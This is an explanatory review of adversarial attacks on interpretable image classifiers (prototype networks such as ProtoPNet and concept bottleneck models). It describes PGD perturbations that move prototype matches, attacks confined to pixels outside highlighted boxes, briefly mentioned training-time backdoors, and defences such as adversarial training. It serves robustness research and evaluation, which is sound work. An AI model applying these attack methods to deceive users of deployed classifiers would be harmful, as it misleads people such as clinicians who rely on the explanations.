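# Adversarial attacks on prototype networks and concept bottleneck models

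## How prototype networks and concept bottleneck models work, and what an attack on them is

Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are interpretable-by-design image classifiers. They compute predictions from quantities that a person can read, so the computation itself serves as the explanation. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, first scores a list of named properties, such as "black wing", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The usual alternative is a black box, an ordinary neural network that needs a separate method to explain its predictions afterwards.

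Rudin (2018) gave the best-known argument for building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation added afterwards is a second model that imitates the first. It cannot match the first everywhere, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary, and a copy that is right 90% of the time misleads readers the other 10%. It can also match the original's predictions while using different features. Her example is a program that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions with a rule about race that the program never uses. An interpretable model avoids both problems, she argues, because its explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes".

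In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to image recognition with a prototype network called ProtoPNet. They stressed that the network uses its explanations during classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) stressed human control instead. For example, a radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can overwrite that one value and see whether the diagnosis changes.

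None of these three works tests a model against someone trying to fool it. Rudin does discuss gaming, in reply to the argument that keeping a model secret protects it from being gamed. She answers that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that raising one's credit score ought to require becoming more creditworthy. This kind of gaming involves people changing their own records, which is very different from adding noise to an image. Koh and colleagues come closest to a robustness claim. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds, paired each species with one kind of place during training, and shuffled the pairings for the test. A standard network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the CBMs misclassified between 48% and 50%. But they did not choose the backgrounds to defeat the model, and they say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

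The stronger belief, that such models also resist deliberate manipulation, is easiest to find in its critics' writing. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) say this belief is common but has never been comprehensively tested. They also describe a general consensus that built-in interpretability makes models safer, citing Rudin's paper among others.

Faithfulness doesn't imply robustness. An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's computation, and a model is robust if small changes to the input don't change that computation. If an attacker changes the computation of a faithful model, the explanation will accurately reflect the changed computation. Faithfulness even gives the attacker a way to change the explanation, because where the explanation is the computation, changing one changes the other.

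### One photograph through ProtoPNet

Most experiments on these models use CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotated attributes. The example here is a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the bird Chen and colleagues use to illustrate their network.

The first component is an encoder, which consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier plus two small extra layers. It turns the photograph, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions holds a patch vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. The grid keeps the photograph's layout, so its upper-right position corresponds to the upper-right part of the photograph.

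The network also stores prototypes, vectors of the same length as a patch vector. Chen and colleagues use ten per species, which makes 2,000 for CUB. For every prototype the network measures the distance to all 49 patch vectors and converts each distance into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the patch vector is from the prototype, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents numerical overflow, according to *This Looks Like Those* (2023). The score increases as the two vectors get closer.

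Papers define $d$ differently. Chen and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance, as does *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) when it restates the formula. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) uses the unsquared distance in the same formula. The difference matters when converting scores back into distances.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe a score of 4 or more as "empirically very high". If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match would score 9.2. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$, a score of 4 requires $d + 1 = 54.6\,(d + 0.0001)$, which gives $d \approx 0.019$. If $d$ is the squared distance, the distance itself is about 0.14. The encoder's last layer keeps every number in a patch vector between 0 and 1, so with 128 numbers per vector, a score of 4 means that patch and prototype differ by roughly 0.012 per number.

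The sparrow's photograph scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head, a similar species. On the same assumption about $\varepsilon$, those scores correspond to $d$ of about 0.019 and 0.31. The score rises steeply as $d$ approaches zero. Reducing $d$ from 0.31 to 0.019 adds 2.5 points, and reducing it from 0.019 to zero would add more than 5. So an attacker can raise the score a lot by moving a patch vector slightly closer to a prototype it is already near.

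For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. A linear layer then computes a total for each species as a weighted sum of the resulting 2,000 numbers. At the start of training, the weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between that prototype and every other species. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that each species' total depends mainly on the scores for its own prototypes. The network predicts the species with the highest total.

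The user sees the photograph with a box around the best-matching region, the training patch that region supposedly resembles, and the score. The linear layer receives only each prototype's highest score, not where in the image it occurred. If the best match for the head prototype moves from the bird's head to its belly and the score stays the same, every species total is unchanged, but the explanation no longer makes sense.

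The training patch comes from prototype projection. Before this step, a prototype is a vector learned in training that need not correspond to any picture. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its own species. Chen and colleagues prove that this leaves a confident, correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little. With ten prototypes per species, their theorem requires a gap of at least 13.9 between the top two species totals. The theorem covers movement of the prototypes during training, not changes in the image.

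Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that without projection or some equivalent, the closest training patch to a prototype could be arbitrarily far away, and showing it to the user would explain nothing. The "this looks like that" explanation therefore depends on which images supply the patches, and an attacker who controls the projection step can choose those images.

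The price in accuracy is modest: on cropped CUB photographs ProtoPNet loses at most 3.5 percentage points against the same encoder without prototypes.

Two later designs matter for the attacks. PIP-Net, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), makes its prototypes compete for each patch, counts them only as evidence for a class, and has no projection step. ProtoViT, by Ma and colleagues, keeps projection but uses a vision transformer as encoder. It builds each prototype from several sub-prototypes and matches these to neighbouring patches by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors. With four sub-prototypes, the highest possible ProtoViT score is 4, so the same score means different things in the two networks. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues including Rudin, has since added an angular similarity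 to ProtoPNet itself, and still describes the self-explanations as faithful.

### The same photograph through a concept bottleneck model

A CBM has two parts. The first, $g$, maps the photograph $x$ to a list of concept scores. The second, $f$, maps that list to a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$ and the photograph affects the label only through the list. For CUB, Koh and colleagues use 112 yes-or-no attributes that describe features such as wing colour and beak shape. Their $g$ is a standard image network with its last layer resized to 112 outputs, and their $f$ is a single linear layer.

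Suppose the sparrow's photograph yields a score of 0.9 for a cone-shaped beak, 0.8 for a brown wing and 0.1 for a red one. The label layer computes a weighted sum of these and the other 109 scores for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total. The explanation is the list of named concepts and their scores, with no comparison to a training image.

The concept annotations are crude because they are assigned by species. The attribute labels for individual photographs are noisy, so Koh and colleagues take a majority vote within each species. If most crow photographs are labelled "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label. All training photographs of one species therefore share the same 112 concept labels, and a network could predict them well by recognising the species first, whether or not the wing is in view.

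Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts.

- In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from photographs, and $f$ separately learns to predict species from the true concept annotations. The two meet only at test time.
- In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ actually produces, mistakes included.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the freer the model is to bend its concept scores towards whatever helps the label.

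| Training mode on CUB | Label error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training closes most of the accuracy gap, which makes it attractive.

Besides providing a readable list of concepts, a CBM lets a user correct their scores, which is called intervention. If the model scores "brown wing" too low because of a shadow, a birdwatcher can correct that score, and $f$ recomputes the label. In the sequential and joint models for CUB, $f$ reads raw scores rather than probabilities, so there is no natural value for "yes". Koh and colleagues therefore use the 95th percentile of that score over the training data for a present concept and the 5th percentile for an absent one. They also correct related concepts together, such as all wing colours,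 and only where the part is visible.

Accuracy on CUB rose substantially under simulated interventions, although a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The independent model benefited most, as expected, because its label layer had been trained on true concept values. These results assume an expert who never makes mistakes. On a second task, grading knee arthritis from x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. One joint model in that experiment had a very small $\lambda$, and using the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. Its concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. This problem is related to leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond what their names mean.

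### What counts as an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to produce a chosen change in the model's output. The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed. A common budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, or about 3% of the range. People rarely notice such a change. But a 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 values, and an attacker can move each one in the most damaging direction, so many small effects add up.

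The standard way to find those directions is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The word "projected" has nothing to do with prototype projection.) The attacker writes down an objective $L$, some quantity to push up, and computes its gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases $L$. Each value then moves one small step $a$ in the better direction, and the attacker trims the accumulated change $\delta$ back to the budget $b$ wherever it has overshot:

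$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-b,\,b]}\big(\delta + a\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta)\big)$$

The attacker repeats this, also keeping every pixel within the valid brightness range. Hoffmann and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 40 repetitions. Four steps in one direction reach the edge of the budget, and the attacker uses the rest to search for a better combination of pixel changes within it.

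The best-known defence, adversarial training, also uses PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues use PGD to search for the most damaging perturbation of each training image, then train the network on the perturbed image. A failed PGD attack doesn't show that a network is robust, because a better objective or more steps might have worked. Ruling out every perturbation within a budget requires a mathematical proof, which is called certified robustness.

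The choice of $L$ determines the type of attack. In a *prediction attack*, the attacker increases the error on the correct label until the predicted label changes. In an *explanation attack*, the attacker changes the cited prototypes or concepts while the predicted label stays the same. For CBMs, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, formulate the explanation attack as maximising the difference between the concept explanations before and after, subject to the budget and to an unchanged predicted label. Explanation attacks matter because people act on explanations. A doctor who reads "bone spur" in a list of concepts may treat the bone spur, whatever the overall grade.

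Many different sets of scores lead to the same label, so an explanation attack can change the scores and keep the label. In a CBM with a linear label layer, raising a single concept score by $\Delta$ changes the winning species' lead over a rival by $\Delta$ times the difference between their two weights for that concept. The label stays the same as long as this change is smaller than the lead for every rival. Prediction attacks are more constrained in one respect, because the label is a function of the scores. An attacker who can only change the image cannot change the label without changing at least one score. Users may not notice that change, since ProtoPNet has 2,000 scores on CUB and a person will look at only a handful.

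Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some can change only the input image, some can tamper with the training data or the training run, and some can alter a finished model before someone else downloads it. This is separate from what they know. PGD changes only the image, but it needs gradients, and therefore normally the model's weights. Baniecki and Biecek assume the attacker has full access to the data and model, which is generous to the attacker but reasonable for finding out where a design fails.

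| The attacker changes | Explanation attack (label stays) | Prediction attack (label changes) |
|---|---|---|
| The input image | Moving a prototype match to the wrong part of the bird (Hoffmann and colleagues); altering pixels outside the highlighted region; erasing or adding concepts (Sinha and colleagues) | Ordinary PGD against the label of a prototype classifier or a CBM |
| The training data or training run | Compressing the photographs of half the species, which distorts similarity scores (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Hidden triggers in a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions (Baniecki and Biecek); backdoors planted through concept labels |
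| The trained model | Replacing bird prototypes with car prototypes (Baniecki and Biecek) | Editing the weights of the label layer directly |

Some of these cases fit their cells only loosely. Hoffmann and colleagues say the compressed photographs could arise by accident when a dataset draws on several sources, and the compression affected accuracy as well as scores. The hidden triggers are backdoors, behaviours planted during training that appear only when an image contains a chosen pattern, so the attacker has to act both during training and when presenting the image. In one version of the PIP-Net attack, the label and the explanation change together, and the false explanation is meant to make the false label look justified.

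## Small image changes that move a prototype match to the wrong place

PrototypeDL, a simpler predecessor of ProtoPNet, classifies handwritten digits. It compares the whole image, rather than parts of it, with stored prototypes that a user can view as pictures of digits. A final linear layer then turns the distances to the prototypes into a label. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a version with 15 prototypes and showed that they could change an image of a 2 so that its best match was a prototype of a 0, while the network still labelled it a 2.

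By one formal measure, this network was perfectly stable. The measure comes from earlier work on self-explaining models, whose output is a sum of readable quantities $h_i(x)$ multiplied by weights $\theta_i(x)$. It takes the largest value, over all perturbed images $x^*$ within the budget, of

$$\frac{\lVert\theta(x^*)-\theta(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x^*)-h(x)\rVert}$$

A low ratio is supposed to mean that the explanation is robust. PrototypeDL's weights are constants, so the numerator is always zero and the model gets the best possible score. But users read the distances to the prototypes, and the ratio doesn't limit how far those distances can jump.

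Zheng and colleagues used PGD to move prototype matches. They optimized for a large average distance to the prototypes of the correct digit and a small average distance to all the others, with a penalty for label errors to try to keep the label fixed. The perturbation budget was 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this kind of data, that is almost ten times the 8/255 common for photographs.

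Before the attack, the image of a 2 was 0.23 away from its nearest prototype, another 2. Afterwards it was 1.29 away from that prototype and 0.94 away from a 0, which had become the nearest of the 15 prototypes. This is an explanation attack because it changed the nearest prototype but left the predicted label the same, which was possible because the linear layer uses all 15 distances.

Across the whole test set, the attack almost erased the difference between the distance to the correct digit's prototypes and the distance to the closest wrong digit's. The effect is less clear in the five digits for which Zheng and colleagues print distances. The perturbed 7 is still closest to a prototype of a 7, and the perturbed 2 isn't close to any prototype, with distances from 0.94 to 1.63. A user might notice that poor fit from the distances, but not from the best-matching picture alone.

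The same approach worked on a second self-explaining network with 12 learned concepts. Zheng and colleagues attributed both results to the encoder, because neither design required it to be stable. They suggested adversarial training as a remedy but didn't try it.

### The Head on Stomach experiment

ProtoPNet's explanations also include a location, which gives an attacker something else to change. Hoffmann and colleagues start from a condition that they think any readable prototype network must meet: two image patches should look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. Their Head on Stomach experiment tests whether a high similarity score implies a resemblance that people can see. (A companion experiment with JPEG compression tests the reverse.)

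They take a correctly classified bird photograph and one of its highest-scoring prototypes, such as a head prototype that the network matches to the bird's head. They then pick a target somewhere senseless, such as the belly. Let $g_{ij}$ be the similarity score between the prototype and the patch vector at row $i$, column $j$ of the grid. Let $S$ be the positions where the prototype originally matched best, and $T$ the target positions. PGD maximises

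$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T} g_{ij}(x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} g_{ij}(x+\delta)$$

The first term raises the average score on the belly, and the second lowers it on the head. PGD runs for 40 steps within the 8/255 budget. Hoffmann and colleagues add noise only to the patches that matter for these scores.

Hoffmann and colleagues ran this attack on three ProtoPNets trained on CUB, with standard convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19) as encoders. The ProtoPNets classified between 75.8% and 79.6% of the unperturbed test photographs correctly. In the example that gives the experiment its name, the best match for a head prototype moved from the head to the stomach and its score rose, although the photograph looked the same to a person. Scores after the attack were often 4 or more, which Hoffmann and colleagues call very high.

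All the perturbed photographs kept their correct labels, even though the attack's objective has no term that protects the label. The linear layer never receives the location of a match, and the attack keeps the chosen prototype's highest score high, so the correct species loses little or no support from that prototype. Hoffmann and colleagues also included only photographs that the network classified correctly both before and after the attack, so their result shows that a match can move without changing the label, but not how often the attack would leave the label unchanged.

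### Why the optimisation succeeds

A similarity score depends only on the distance between two internal vectors. Prototype projection ensures that one of them, the prototype, corresponds to a real training patch, but nothing similar ensures that the test image's patch vector matches what a person sees there. If an attacker can move the belly's vector close to the head prototype, the score will be high even if the belly looks nothing like a head.

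The required movement can be short. Suppose the belly patch starts with a score of 1 against the head prototype. With the squared distance and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the two vectors are about 0.76 apart, and a score of 4 needs them within about 0.14. If patch vectors have 128 numbers, each between 0 and 1, the belly's vector has to move only about 6% of the distance between opposite corners of the space, which is 11.3.

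The attacker can also change many pixel values. Each position in the 7 × 7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that small pixel changes $\delta_k$ change one number in the patch vector by $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If every change has size $b$ and the same sign as its weight, the total is $b\sum_k |w_k|$. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically only $b\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$. When the weights are of similar size, matching the signs makes the total larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55. PGD uses the gradient to find the matching signs. It has to control all 128 numbers at once, which is harder than controlling one, but it has 24 pixel values for each.

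ProtoPNet's training does little to prevent small image changes from moving a prototype match to the wrong place. Two of its training terms pull patch vectors towards prototypes of their own species and push them away from those of other species, but only for the training images and ordinary variants such as rotated or flipped copies. Patch vectors can be well placed for all of these images and still move a long way when noise absent from training is added.

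### Adversarial training and its price

The examples in the main paper are successful cases that Hoffmann and colleagues chose to show. To measure a success rate, they drew 200 correctly classified test photographs at random and ran the attack on the five highest-scoring prototypes in each, targeting a different grid position from the original. They counted the attack as successful on a prototype if its score was then higher at the target than at the original position, and on a photograph if it succeeded on any of the five prototypes.

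They then repeated the test on networks trained with a fast variant of adversarial training, which computes each training perturbation with one gradient step instead of many. The training perturbations had the same 8/255 budget.

| Encoder and training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy under a label attack | Photographs where a match moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
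| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The definition of success is lenient. The target could be next to the original position, so a match might only move from one part of the head to another, and the new score didn't have to be high. A photograph counted as a success if the attack worked on one of five prototypes, so a rate of 93% per photograph could mean a rate as low as 18.6% per prototype. The 99.5% means that an attacker who accepts any displaced match will almost always get one, not that a head match can be moved to the belly in 99.5% of photographs.

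Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by about two thirds. Hoffmann and colleagues hadn't assumed it would help, because it trains a network to keep its labels and their attack doesn't change labels. It probably helped because a network can resist label attacks by making its patch vectors less sensitive to pixel changes, which also makes matches harder to move. Training directly against displaced matches, which is closer to what Zheng and colleagues had proposed, might work better, but Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test it.

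The defence lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about 20 percentage points, far more than the 3.5 points at most that ProtoPNet loses by using prototypes. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) had earlier reported much the same result after applying the same fast method to ProtoPNet on CUB. With ResNet-34, accuracy was 57.9% on clean photographs and 18.4% under a label attack at 8/255. With VGG-16, it was 60.1% and 10.3%. A birdwatcher would probably not accept a classifier that is wrong on two photographs in five to protect against an attack that still works on about three in ten.

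### Does this count against prototypes in particular?

One could object that adversarial noise fools nearly every neural network, so fooling this one reveals nothing about prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues largely accept the premise. They call such noise a known weak spot and the result of Head on Stomach "not overly surprising", but they consider applying such noise to an interpretability mechanism new.

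The reply is a good one for labels. The 0.0% in the table comes from an ordinary prediction attack, and standard classifiers without prototypes also fail under such attacks. There is some evidence that ProtoPNet does worse. Nakka and Salzmann compared it with an attentional pooling network, which has no prototypes and computes its labels from maps of the important image regions. When classifying 196 car models under PGD with a budget of only 2/255, the attention network kept 16% to 29% accuracy, depending on the encoder, while ProtoPNet kept 2% to 6%.

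They trace this to ProtoPNet's tendency to learn prototypes from the background and to the closeness of prototypes from different classes. In one example, they attacked four photographs of a black-footed albatross, and ProtoPNet misclassified all four. In two of them, the misleading match was to a background prototype. In another, the network matched the bird's wing to a prototype of a beak. Hoffmann and colleagues later produced this kind of mismatch on purpose, but here it was a side effect of an attack meant to change the predicted label.

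The results were mixed, however, when Nakka and Salzmann computed perturbations on a separate VGG-16 classifier and applied them to ProtoPNet and the attention network, as an attacker without access to the model's weights might do. With a VGG-16 encoder, ProtoPNet kept 27.8% accuracy and the attention network kept 12.5%. With ResNet-34, ProtoPNet kept 45.0% and the attention network kept 50.8%. The comparison covers only one alternative network and one set of cars, so it can't settle whether prototypes make labels easier to attack.

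The reply is weaker for explanations. An ordinary classifier doesn't output which part of a bird resembles which training photograph, so a perturbation can't make that comparison false. ProtoPNet outputs such a comparison with every prediction. After the attack, the explanation is still faithful to the computation, but we can no longer infer "this looks like that" from "these vectors are close". A prototype network is only readable if that inference holds.

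Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which small perturbations also changed the explanations that separate methods produce for trained networks, again without changing the output. A user who replaced ProtoPNet with a black box and an explanation tool would face the same problem, as well as Rudin's objections about faithfulness. The experiments remove a supposed advantage of prototype networks over black boxes, but they don't show that black boxes are better.

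Hoffmann and colleagues say they do not dispute the general usefulness of prototype-based explanations, and they describe their paper as "a call for caution". They worry most about medical imaging. Anyone can see that matching a belly to a head is a mistake, but a user who hopes to learn about a disease from the network's matches may have no independent way to tell a sensible match from an absurd one.

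### Newer prototype networks

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) later measured this effect in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They drew a 72 × 72 pixel box around a prototype's best match and listed which of CUB's 15 annotated bird parts fell inside it. They then added noise to the photograph and listed the parts again. Their stability score is the share of cases in which the two lists are identical. This is strict, since losing even one eye from the box counts as a change.

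With random noise, ProtoPNet scored between 53.8% and 60.4% across five encoders. Three later designs, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, mostly scored somewhat higher, with TesNet reaching 67.5%. ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, scored below 30%. So matches often move even when the noise isn't designed to move them. Huang and colleagues also used PGD to attack the map of similarity scores, and report that the results agree with those for random noise.

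Their redesign trains the encoder's final grid to keep the spatial layout of its earlier layers, and it lets each prototype count only towards its own species. With ResNet-34, it raised stability from ProtoPNet's 53.8% to 72.1% and accuracy from 79.2% to 84.0%. Some instability therefore comes from design choices that can be improved without the heavy computation of adversarial training. But with VGG-19, stability rose only from 60.4% to 63.5%, and these figures are for random noise, which is a much weaker test than a perturbation computed for a particular target.

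The same limit applies to the best evidence in favour of PIP-Net. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared it with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on four datasets, in a test partly modelled on Hoffmann and colleagues' work. They slightly changed brightness, contrast and colour, and added mild noise, blur and compression, all at once. PIP-Net's matches and scores were the most stable of the three. Schlinge and colleagues expected this, because PIP-Net is trained to assign two altered views of the same patch to the same prototype. This training covers the kind of change used in the test, but not the worst perturbation within a budget, and a network that is stable in the test can still be fragile under that perturbation.

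ProtoViT has been tested against a gradient-based attack, but the noise was added outside the highlighted box. Ma and colleagues report a location change of 21.7%, compared with 24.0% for ProtoPNet, and concede that their model is "not entirely immune". Baniecki and Biecek attacked both ProtoViT and PIP-Net in 2025, but they did so by tampering with the trained model or the training process. Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the Head on Stomach experiment on either network.

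ProtoViT and PIP-Net would both change the attacker's task. Against ProtoViT, an attacker would have to steer several neighbouring patch vectors at once, one for each sub-prototype, but would have more pixels to work with. PIP-Net has no stored prototype vector to steer a patch towards, so an attacker would need to make the chosen prototype outscore the others at the target patch but not at its original position. Neither obstacle looks insurmountable, but how much protection they give is an open question.

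## Changes outside the highlighted region that alter the prototype explanation

ProtoPNet draws a box around the image region that matches a prototype. In most prototype networks, the similarity score for such a region also depends on pixels outside the box, and often on the whole image. An attacker can therefore change the explanation by altering only pixels outside the box, which users will naturally assume had no effect on the score.

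### How much of the photograph one grid position depends on

The patch vector at each grid position depends on a much larger area than its own square of 32 × 32 pixels. This area is called its receptive field. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the layer below, each value in that window comes from another window further down, and so on to the pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of the resulting area:

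$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. A stride of 2 halves the width of the grid, so the windows of all later layers cover twice as many pixels.

VGG-16, one of the encoders in Nakka and Salzmann's experiments, has a receptive field 212 pixels wide. Its 13 convolutional layers have a window width of 3 and a stride of 1, and they form five blocks that each end with a pooling layer of width 2 and stride 2. The receptive field starts at 1 pixel. In the first block, the two convolutional layers add 2 pixels each and the pooling layer adds 1, which makes 5. The later blocks add 10, 28, 56 and 112. ProtoPNet's two extra layers have windows of width 1, so they add nothing.

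The patch vector at the centre of the grid therefore depends on 212 of the photograph's 224 pixels in each direction, or about 90% of its area. A vector in a corner of the grid depends on about 30% of the area, because much of its receptive field lies beyond the edge of the photograph. The average over all 49 positions is 52.5%. For ResNet-34, the formula gives a receptive field 899 pixels wide, so every position depends on the entire photograph.

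The box is far smaller. To draw it, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of values. If those values lie close together, the box measures roughly 50 × 50 pixels. The enlargement also interpolates smoothly between the 49 scores, which makes the heatmap look much more detailed than it is.

This procedure assumes that a position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the photograph. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out how easily that assumption could fail. If someone swapped the rows and columns of the grid just before comparing it with the prototypes, each prototype would still have the same best-matching patch vector. Every score and prediction would stay the same, but the boxes would appear in the wrong places.

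In practice the boxes are less arbitrary than this. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) showed that the influence of pixels follows a bell curve around the centre of the receptive field, and that the area with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A box may therefore be roughly right for an ordinary photograph, but an attacker can combine the weak influences of the pixels outside it, which far outnumber those inside.

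### The spatial misalignment benchmark

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) take the prototype with the highest similarity score for each test photograph in CUB and draw its box, this time around the top 10% of values. They then measure how far PGD can lower that score by changing only the pixels outside the box. If the score depended only on the pixels inside, PGD could not lower it.

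PGD runs for 40 steps of at most 0.01 each, with a total budget of 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is nearly 13 times the 8/255 budget of the Head on Stomach experiment, and a person could see the change. Sacha and colleagues report four results:

- *Location change* compares the boxes before and after the attack. It is 1 minus their shared area divided by their combined area.
- *Activation change* is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls.
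- *Rank change* is the number of additional prototypes from other species that outscore the chosen prototype after the attack.
- *Accuracy change* is the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

The experiments covered ProtoPNet and three later designs, all with ResNet-34 as the encoder. The table also includes the best version of each network after a repair called compensation.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
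|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, compensated | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet, compensated | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, compensated | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
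| ProtoTree, compensated | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |

The boxes moved less than these percentages might suggest. A box that keeps its size and slides sideways by about 14% of its width has a location change of 24%. Some boxes may have moved farther than the average, but a typical box stayed on much the same part of the bird. Ma and colleagues report a location change in the same range for ProtoViT.

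The attack only lowers a prototype's highest score, though, and isn't designed to move the box. The attack in Head on Stomach also raised the score at a chosen target. A small location change in this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a network would resist an attacker who wants to move a match.

ProtoPNet's activation change also needs careful interpretation because its score is very sensitive at short distances. For the clay-coloured sparrow's head prototype, a drop of 23.7% would reduce the score from 3.954 to about 3.02. On the earlier assumption about $\varepsilon$, $d$ would rise from 0.019 to 0.051, which is still far closer than the Brewer's sparrow prototype at 0.31. TesNet's similarity function instead projects patch vectors onto the prototypes, so the same movement of a patch vector may reduce its score by a smaller percentage. Sacha and colleagues credit this function for TesNet's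 good results, since TesNet did about as well when they trained it without its special training terms.

The rank change is easier to compare because it depends only on the order of the scores. In ProtoPNet, 13.5 prototypes from other species overtook the one that had been the best match. ProtoTree's rank change of 12.7 is proportionally larger, because ProtoTree has only about 200 prototypes on CUB, while ProtoPNet has 2,000.

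The attack also changed some predicted labels, even though it targeted a single similarity score. ProtoTree lost 12.1 percentage points of accuracy and ProtoPNet lost 8.2. A prediction attack confined to the same pixels would probably reduce accuracy further, because it would optimise directly for a wrong label.

ProtoPNet's explanations changed less under attack with VGG-16 than with ResNet-34, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. The activation change was 7.0% instead of 23.7%, and the rank change was 1.2 instead of 13.5. Accuracy still fell under attack, from 71.0% to 64.9%.

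### Training the network to ignore what lies outside

The compensation combines an alignment loss with masking augmentation. During training, the network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's highlighted region blacked out. The alignment loss penalises any difference between that prototype's two similarity maps. Masking augmentation covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs.

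For ProtoPNet on CUB, the alignment loss alone, at its highest weight, reduced the activation change to 2.9%, but the attack still lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. With masking alone, the activation change was larger, at 5.0%, but the attack lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, and accuracy on clean photographs rose to 78.6%. Masking adds almost nothing to the training time, while the alignment loss adds about 40%.

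Masking alone didn't work everywhere. On a dataset of car photographs, ProtoPNet's activation change was 28.3% with masking and 28.4% without it. Using both components together reduced the change to 1.3% and raised accuracy under attack from 78.1% to 86.4%. ProtoPool barely improved on CUB with any combination.

These are good results for a defence that barely reduces clean accuracy, especially since adversarial training reduced it by 20 points in Hoffmann and colleagues' work. But the defence addresses a narrower attack, because it trains the network to ignore missing surroundings and the benchmark tests whether changed surroundings can suppress a match. Neither the training nor the benchmark includes an attacker who creates a stronger match elsewhere.

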